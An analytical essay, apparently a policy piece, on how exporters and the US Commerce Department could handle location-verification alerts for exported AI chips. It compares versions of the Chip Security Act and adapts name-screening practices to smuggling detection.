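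Like a slow reply, a gap in the records is ambiguous. If the Warsaw company sold a server, its chips might stop reporting, but they would also stop if a technician unplugged it to replace a fan. Nvidia plans to keep checking customers' sites after shipment, which could settle some of these cases, but even a visit may be inconclusive, as Megaspeed's refusal to open boxes showed.

### When a company would have to tell BIS

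The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require location checks on exported AI chips. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act and two other bills on chip exports, and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. By 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text.

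Three earlier versions differ on what evidence would oblige a company to report to BIS. The first is the 2025 bill, whose text the House Select Committee on China published. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the second, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, offered the third in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

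| Version | What triggers a report | Is the duty certain? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill | "Credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to another user or shows signs of tampering | Yes, within 180 days |
| March 2026 | The check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Yes, within a year |
| June 2026 | The same | No, the final rule "may include" it |

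The March wording reverses the burden of evidence. Under the 2025 wording, a company needed some reason to believe that a chip was in the wrong place before it had to report, and a slow reply alone would hardly have been enough. Under the March wording, the company must report when it can't show that the chip is in an acceptable place. A broken network link could therefore lead to a report even if nobody suspects smuggling.

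Both 2026 versions soften this by allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the checking mechanism before a report is due. The Commerce Department would decide how long that is, and its decision could matter more than any other detail. If the limit were an hour, a company would have to report many ordinary network faults. A 90-day limit would prevent most of those reports but give a smuggler three months to move the chips.

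The 2026 versions also set a narrower test than the 2025 bill. If the Warsaw company moved its servers to Kraków without telling anyone, the servers would be in the wrong place under the 2025 wording but not in a destination of concern under the 2026 versions. Huizenga's amendment defines such destinations as countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Commerce Department chooses. That includes Belarus, about 150 km from Warsaw. A chip's reply to a landmark in Warsaw would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out Belarus, while 40 milliseconds would be enough to rule out China.

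Besides timed replies, the amendment accepts regular on-site audits and regular statements from a US company or another reliable body that all the chips are accounted for. What counts as a failure to confirm would depend on the method. For a company that relies on such statements, a late form could count as a failure.

Who has to report is also unsettled. The 2025 bill put the duty on the export licence holder. In its answers to critics, CAIS Action Fund, which campaigned for that version, stressed that companies would receive the location data and that agencies would get no live feed. The June amendment would require the Commerce Department to ask the public which kinds of companies the requirement should cover. It would also let the department keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

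BIS would need people to read the reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would create work for ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. The tasks it lists for them include writing regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not investigating alerts. If the rule covered a million chips and one in a thousand stayed unconfirmed each month, BIS would receive 1,000 reports a month, or 100 for each new employee, even if all ten did nothing else.

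In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. AI Frontiers expects a firmware update to be enough, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Sending a timed reply is probably easy, but only a large trial could show whether the rate of false alerts would be tolerable across hundreds of thousands of chips.

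### How an alert differs from a name hit

A name hit and a location alert are both reasons for an exporter to look more closely, and most of either kind may turn out to be innocent. The evidence behind them is quite different, as the table shows.

| | Name hit | Location alert |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A party's name or address with a list entry | A reply, or its absence, with what the expected place allows |
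| Fact to establish | Whether the party is the listed one | Where the chip is, and whether it may be there |
| Control of the goods | The exporter can usually hold them | The buyer already has them |
| Repeating the test | Same data, same score | The result can change in minutes |
| Main cost of a false alarm | A delayed order and a reviewer's time | An inquiry into a working data centre |

A reviewer can usually resolve a name hit with documents, such as the Hamburg radio maker's register extract. A location alert is about where a chip physically is. A later fast reply from the chip can settle that, but if none ever comes, someone may have to go to the data centre and read the serial numbers.

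Finding the chip doesn't always settle whether anyone broke the law. The operator may have sent a faulty server abroad for repair, which could be legal. A chip can also be in the right building and still serve a forbidden user. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that location alone does not show who is using a chip. The objection is sound, and the new rule on remote access makes it more important, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Warsaw without moving it. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. A location check covers only the first, but it can still be useful against smugglers who physically move the chips.

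The exporter also has less power to prevent harm after a location alert than after a screening match. It can hold an order while a reviewer checks a name, but it can't take back a server that has been running for eight months. Huizenga's amendment would not direct the Commerce Department to require a remote "kill switch" or a device that stops a chip from working outside a certain area. The exporter could still hold the customer's next delivery.

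A chip location alert is much easier to retest than a name match. A customer's name that scores 91 today will score 91 tomorrow unless someone changes the data or the software, but a second message to a chip may get through after congestion has cleared. Delays can only make a chip look farther away, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on its distance. If nine replies take 20 milliseconds and the tenth takes 1.2 milliseconds, the chip was within 120 km of the landmark when it sent the tenth.

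Repeated failures are less informative than repeated successes because many failures can have the same cause. Ten messages blocked by the same firewall amount to one piece of evidence. One damaged cable can produce alerts for 5,000 chips at once, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling. Name hits are less likely to arrive in bursts, except when an agency adds many names to a list.

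A false match in screening mostly delays a customer's order, while a false location alert may require the data-centre operator to search its racks and explain itself to its supplier. Under the March wording, BIS might also receive a report. An operator in a country with a poor network could face repeated false alerts, much as people with common names face repeated false matches.

An exporter is strictly liable for a sale to a listed customer, but if a customer secretly moves chips to China, the exporter's liability is likely to depend more on what it knew. An alert adds to that knowledge, so ignoring months of alerts while continuing to supply the customer could be as risky as ignoring a name hit. Under Huizenga's amendment, failing to file a required report would itself violate the Export Control Reform Act, even if the alert turned out to be false.

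## Which screening practices suit chip location alerts

Exporters have years of practice with name hits, but no company has yet had to handle location alerts on a large scale. Seven practices from name screening could help, and researchers have already proposed some of them for chips. The case for the others is inferred from how name screening works, since no published plan for location checks appears to include them.

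| Screening practice | Does it suit location alerts? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Treat an alert as a red flag | Yes | Proposed by researchers |
| Do cheap checks first | Yes, if reviewers group the alerts | Order proposed, grouping inferred |
| Write down why each alert was cleared | Yes, with the reply times | Proposed for inspections, otherwise inferred |
| Separate the reviewer from whoever decides on a report | Yes, even more than for names | Inferred |
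| Test the threshold on known cases | Yes, but someone has to stage the moves | Calibration proposed, staged moves inferred |
| Check a sample of what raised no alert | Yes, and it may find more than in screening | Proposed by researchers |
| Store clearances | Only in part | Inferred |

### Treating an alert as a red flag

A red flag obliges an exporter to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a suspicious result for a chip should likewise lead to an investigation, and to enforcement only if the investigation confirms a violation. They also point out that exporters are not allowed to "self-blind", or avoid information that could reveal a problem. BIS does not appear to have said whether a location alert counts as a red flag, but a manufacturer would find it hard to defend turning off its alerts to avoid reading them.

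A single alert can't be treated as a finding, because chips that haven't moved will sometimes fail a location check. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated checks that use a 5G radio built into the chip's package, with the time limit set so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass. At that rate, a chip checked hourly would fail about nine times a year without ever moving, and a group of 64 such chips would produce about three failures every two days.

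An earlier design erases a key inside the chip after a failed check, so the chip can't start again. This would eventually disable chips whose owners had followed the rules. The newer design, which builds on the earlier one, only pauses a chip that fails until it passes another check.

Some operators will delay a chip's replies to hide its position. AI Frontiers notes that this would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. That would be a reason to investigate, although a badly congested network could temporarily produce the same result.

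### Cheap checks before inspections

A reviewer of name hits reads the list entry before asking the customer for documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar order for chips, using timed replies for continuous monitoring, video inspections as a regular supplement, and visits for high-risk exports or unexplained results. They cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Visits need trained people in many countries. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in-person inspections "don't really happen" (interview in Semiconductor Engineering, *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*).

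The easiest check is to measure again. Rajaraman and colleagues flag a chip only if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If a compliant chip fails one check in 1,000 on average and its failures are independent, the chance of flagging it in any given run of 1,000 checks is about one in a million. A run takes about 17 hours with a check every minute, but about six weeks with a check every hour.

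Alerts caused by the same network fault are not independent. With hourly checks, a nine-hour outage would flag every chip in the building. A company that opened a separate case for each alert, as it does for each name hit, could have thousands of cases from one broken cable. It should instead group alerts that share a site, network provider or landmark and that began at about the same time, and give each group to one reviewer.

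Nearby machines can also help explain an alert. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, told Semiconductor Engineering about a method in which neighbouring systems keep contacting one another, so they can detect when a server leaves. This could help a reviewer distinguish a missing server from a failed connection to the outside world, but it would not detect a smuggler who moved all the servers together.

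### Written reasons and a separate decision

"Network fault" is as uninformative a reason for clearing a location alert as "Not a match" is for clearing a name. The record should include the reply times, the landmark, the time limit, the evidence of a fault and the reviewer's name. Keeping the raw data matters more for location alerts than for name screening, because a reviewer can compare two names again years later but can't recreate the network congestion at the time of an alert.

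Avellar and Grunewald ask inspectors to write a report on each visit, listing the chips they checked, any discrepancies and the explanations. Extending this to the alerts that reviewers clear from a desk, probably most of them, is a small step.

The person who reviews an alert should not also decide alone whether to tell BIS. The manufacturer hopes for another order and the customer wants to keep its supply, so both may prefer an innocent explanation. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to chip smuggling because "it's profitable". Strict liability discourages exporters from explaining away name hits, but it is a weaker deterrent when a customer moves chips after the sale, and the exporter may prefer not to find out.

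Two people can read the same visit differently, as happened with Megaspeed. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, with some equipment still in boxes. Nvidia's general counsel nevertheless stopped the shipments because Megaspeed seemed reluctant to open some of the boxes.

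Senator Mike Rounds said at the hearing that Commerce Department investigators had asked in May 2025 for records on sales to Megaspeed, a month before Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. He asked when Nvidia had told the department it was stopping sales, and Huang said he didn't know the details. The question would be easy to answer if a named person outside sales had to decide by a fixed date whether to stop sales and write the decision down.

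### Testing on chips in known places

An exporter tests its name-matching threshold on names whose correct result is already known. For location checks, the simplest test cases are chips that an inspector has just seen. Rajaraman and colleagues measure honest replies at each radio cell and use the results to set that cell's time limit, because a single limit for every site would be too strict in some places and too loose in others.

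A looser limit causes fewer false alerts but leaves more room to hide a chip:

hidden distance = 100 km × (time limit − fastest honest reply, in milliseconds)

On ordinary 5G, the gap in the simulation was about 39 milliseconds, which could hide a chip up to 3,900 km away. A 5G service designed for short delays cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km. These estimates assume a cell with no other traffic, and the gap could be larger in a busy one.

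Tests on chips that have not been diverted show only how often the system raises false alerts. To estimate how many diverted chips it would miss, someone has to move chips on purpose. A manufacturer could install a few servers in Manila, register them as being in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and see whether the system raises an alert. Manila is about 2,400 km from Singapore, nearly as far as Shenzhen, so the test would simulate a diversion to Shenzhen without sending a restricted chip to China. Planned relocations and repairs would provide more cases. If the system caught all of ten staged moves, its miss rate could still be as high as about a quarter, so the manufacturer would need dozens of them.

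The test should also use the networks that customers use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applied a delay check to a rented cloud GPU and could narrow the GPU's location only to a continent. The check also accepted one wrong location in northern Europe, which other network evidence then ruled out. Continent-level accuracy might be enough to show that a chip in Warsaw is not in China, but it would be little help for a chip in Hanoi, which is on the same continent as China.

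### Checking chips that raised no alert

Sending only doubtful cases for closer review works if the initial check flags them. *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification* (2026) tested such a system on phone location data, most of it synthetic. Three of the six kinds of faked location scored above the acceptance threshold, so the system would not have required stronger proof.

A chip could also falsely pass a location check. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler might use fast private cables to make a chip appear closer than it would over its ordinary connection, or take control of a landmark server. The cables can't carry a signal faster than light travels in fibre, but they could get a distant chip's reply back within a loose time limit. A compromised landmark server could report any response time.

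Uninstalled chips are another gap, because they can't report their location. Huang told senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips often stay in boxes at data centres for weeks or months, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A company that samples only the chips already reporting to it would miss these, so it should sample from its sales records instead.

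Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to check such a sample without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. A smuggler would have trouble getting a chip back from China in time. Data centres already remove chips routinely. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

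Random checks may be much more productive for chip locations than for name screening. If smugglers had diverted 5% of the chips in a region, 60 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. An exporter with five listed parties among 100,000 customers would have to investigate about 45,000 customers for the same chance of finding at least one listed party. No one knows the true share of diverted chips, and a random sample would be one of the few ways to estimate it.

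The requests have to come as a surprise. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the March version of the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which would give an operator time to rearrange the evidence. The criticism is fair, though "periodic" doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from requiring unannounced audits.

### Clearances that expire

A false-hit list works because the facts behind a clearance usually change slowly. Next month, the Hamburg radio maker will still be a different company from the St Petersburg firm. But a chip that was in Johor on Monday can be on a plane on Tuesday, so clearing one alert should never suppress the next one from the same chip.

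A company can still store the explanation. If an operator shows that its traffic takes a detour that adds four milliseconds, the reviewer can allow for the delay instead of asking about it every week. The allowance should have an end date, and should lapse earlier if the chips change owner or site, a new customer starts using them, or the network route changes.

The company needs up-to-date information to notice such changes. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department could require companies to supply the details for its record of chips and their users. If the department shared changes with the manufacturer, the manufacturer could automatically reopen an old clearance when a new user appeared. The amendment doesn't provide for this.

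Smugglers could also exploit allowances. An operator could send its traffic through a distant city for months, obtain an allowance of 20 milliseconds and then move the chips almost 2,000 km without triggering an alert. The manufacturer should therefore never allow a delay so long that a reply could come from a destination of concern. An honest operator whose network is slower than that will have to rely on inspections.

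### A slow reply from Johor

Suppose the Californian manufacturer has sold eight servers, each with eight AI accelerators, to Selat Compute, an invented data-centre company in Johor. The nearest landmark is about 40 km away in Singapore. The 64 chips normally reply within one millisecond, and the manufacturer has set a limit of three. At two o'clock one Monday morning, all 64 start taking 24 milliseconds to reply.

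A chip that replies in 24 milliseconds could be up to 2,400 km away. That range includes the Chinese island of Hainan and part of Myanmar, which is also under a US arms embargo. A reply would have to arrive within about 19 milliseconds to rule out China, and within about 11 to rule out Myanmar as well.

The manufacturer has reasons to take the alert seriously. Avellar and Grunewald list Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as places with a high risk of diversion. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork.

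The reviewer opens one case for all 64 chips and works through the checks in order of cost. The days in the table are invented.

| Step | Would help to clear the alert | Would escalate it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: compare with other customers nearby | Their chips slowed down at the same minute | Only Selat's chips are slow |
| Days 1–2: keep measuring, from a second landmark too | Each chip sends a signed reply within 3 ms | The fastest reply is still 24 ms |
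| Day 3: ask Selat and its network provider | The provider confirms a damaged cable | Their accounts conflict, or Selat doesn't answer |
| Day 6: video tour directed by the reviewer | Staff find every server the reviewer asks for | Serial numbers are missing, or Selat refuses |
| Day 10: visit | All 64 chips are there and working | Chips are missing, or the servers are dummies |

Only the fast replies or the visit would clear the alert completely. A damaged cable explains why the chips reply slowly but doesn't show where they are, because a smuggler could take advantage of a real outage. So the reviewer should keep the case open until the cable is working again and the chips reply on time.

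If 48 chips recover on Tuesday and 16 stay slow, damage to the outside cable no longer explains the delay. Staff could connect the two slow servers to a cable that serves two fast ones. If the 16 chips then reply in one millisecond, the old cable or switch was at fault. If they stay slow, the chips signing the replies may not be in those servers.

The odds rule for name hits also applies to location alerts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds of diversion start at 1 to 50. If 60% of innocent slowdowns also affect the neighbours, but only 1% of diversions coincide with such a slowdown, a shared slowdown reduces the odds to 1 to 3,000. If half of smugglers would refuse an inspection but only 1% of honest operators would, a refusal raises the original odds to even. Even odds are far from proof, but the manufacturer should hold Selat's next order and escalate the case.

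The Chip Security Act is not yet law, so no report is due under it. If it passes and the Commerce Department allows 14 days to verify or repair a checking mechanism, whether a report is due would depend on the wording.

| Position on day 14 | "Credible information" (2025) | "Fails to confirm" (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip has replied within 3 ms | No report | No report |
| Replies take 8 ms, with no explanation | Only with other evidence of a move | No report, since 8 ms rules out China and Myanmar |
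| Replies take 24 ms, and the provider confirms a damaged cable | Probably no report | Report, unless an accepted inspection has found the chips |
| Selat has refused an inspection | Probably a report | Report |
| Inspectors have found dummy servers | Report | Report |

A marked-up draft of the earlier bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would require licence holders to report "promptly" once they had credible information. Under that wording, if the manufacturer found dummy servers on day 10, it could not wait until day 14 to report them. The June amendment would have the same effect as the March wording only if the Commerce Department chose to include a reporting duty in its final rule.

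### Where the analogy fails

An exporter can check a name carefully because it can hold the order in the meantime. The 64 accelerators in Johor, however, stay with the buyer during the review, and if someone is moving them, each day of questions gives the smuggler more time. After a slow reply, it is reasonable to take another measurement before acting, but a refused inspection should prompt action without waiting for the next scheduled step.

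The manufacturer can hold future orders, but this stops only its own deliveries, and the customer may still get chips from other sellers. Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off, according to Bloomberg findings reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

Location checks have one advantage over name checks: someone can go and count the chips, and a second careful count should give the same number. Careful reviewers of names may disagree, because they usually have to infer from documents whether two companies are the same. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its export compliance.

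Inspectors still have to confirm that the chips they count are real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and requiring powered-on chips to authenticate themselves. An inspector could also choose a server, unplug it, and check whether the eight chips that should be in it stop responding.

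Exporters can tune name screening using past hits and settlements that describe what went wrong. No similar records exist for location alerts, so any threshold chosen now is provisional. In the smuggling cases that Rajaraman and colleagues cite, investigators worked from shipping and payment records, often years later, and had no data from the chips themselves. Nvidia could help by publishing, from its Fleet Intelligence records, how often chips at confirmed sites fail a location check.

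### The dispute over false reports

Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argued in Tech Policy Press in May 2025 that legitimate firms would spend time and money on unproven tracking systems and on "reporting false positives", while smugglers found ways around the systems. He called the likely result "regulatory theater". The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the technology more broadly in March 2026. Its chief executive, John Neuffer, called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips abroad (SIA, 2026).

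Experience with name screening supports part of this objection. Nearly all hits concern innocent parties, and the exporters who review them are mostly trying to obey the law. The burden would also fall most heavily on data centres with poor networks.

Supporters reply that even unreliable leads help an agency with few investigators. AI Frontiers argues that an early signal would let BIS act faster and choose its targets better, though it says the agency is "sorely underfunded" and probably couldn't stop smuggling without more staff. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave a gap. They add that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

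Screening also supports this reply, because a system can be worth running even when 99% of its hits are false. But exporters clear those hits themselves, and BIS never hears about most of them. CAIS Action Fund relied on the same division of work when it defended the 2025 bill, writing that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March wording removed that condition, so the defence no longer applies.

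The number of false reports would then depend mainly on how much time companies have to check. Suppose location checks produce 200 cases a year, two of which are real diversions. If companies have time to settle 190 of the innocent cases, BIS receives ten reports, and one in five is real. If the deadline is so short that they settle only 100, BIS receives 100 reports, 98 of them false. Companies do much of the same work either way, but with the short deadline BIS has to repeat it.

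CAIS Action Fund also complains of a catch-22, in which trade associations oppose deploying the technology and then object that nobody has tested it at a global scale. A trial period could address both sides' concerns. Companies would run the checks and record the results, but they would only have to report credible evidence until the Commerce Department knew how often chips that are where they should be fail the checks.

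If companies do the first review, they may explain away real diversions. BIS could check for this by auditing a random sample of closed cases, including the reply times and the reasons for each clearance. If companies had closed 198 cases as network faults, an auditor could check 20 of them against the network providers' fault records in a few days.
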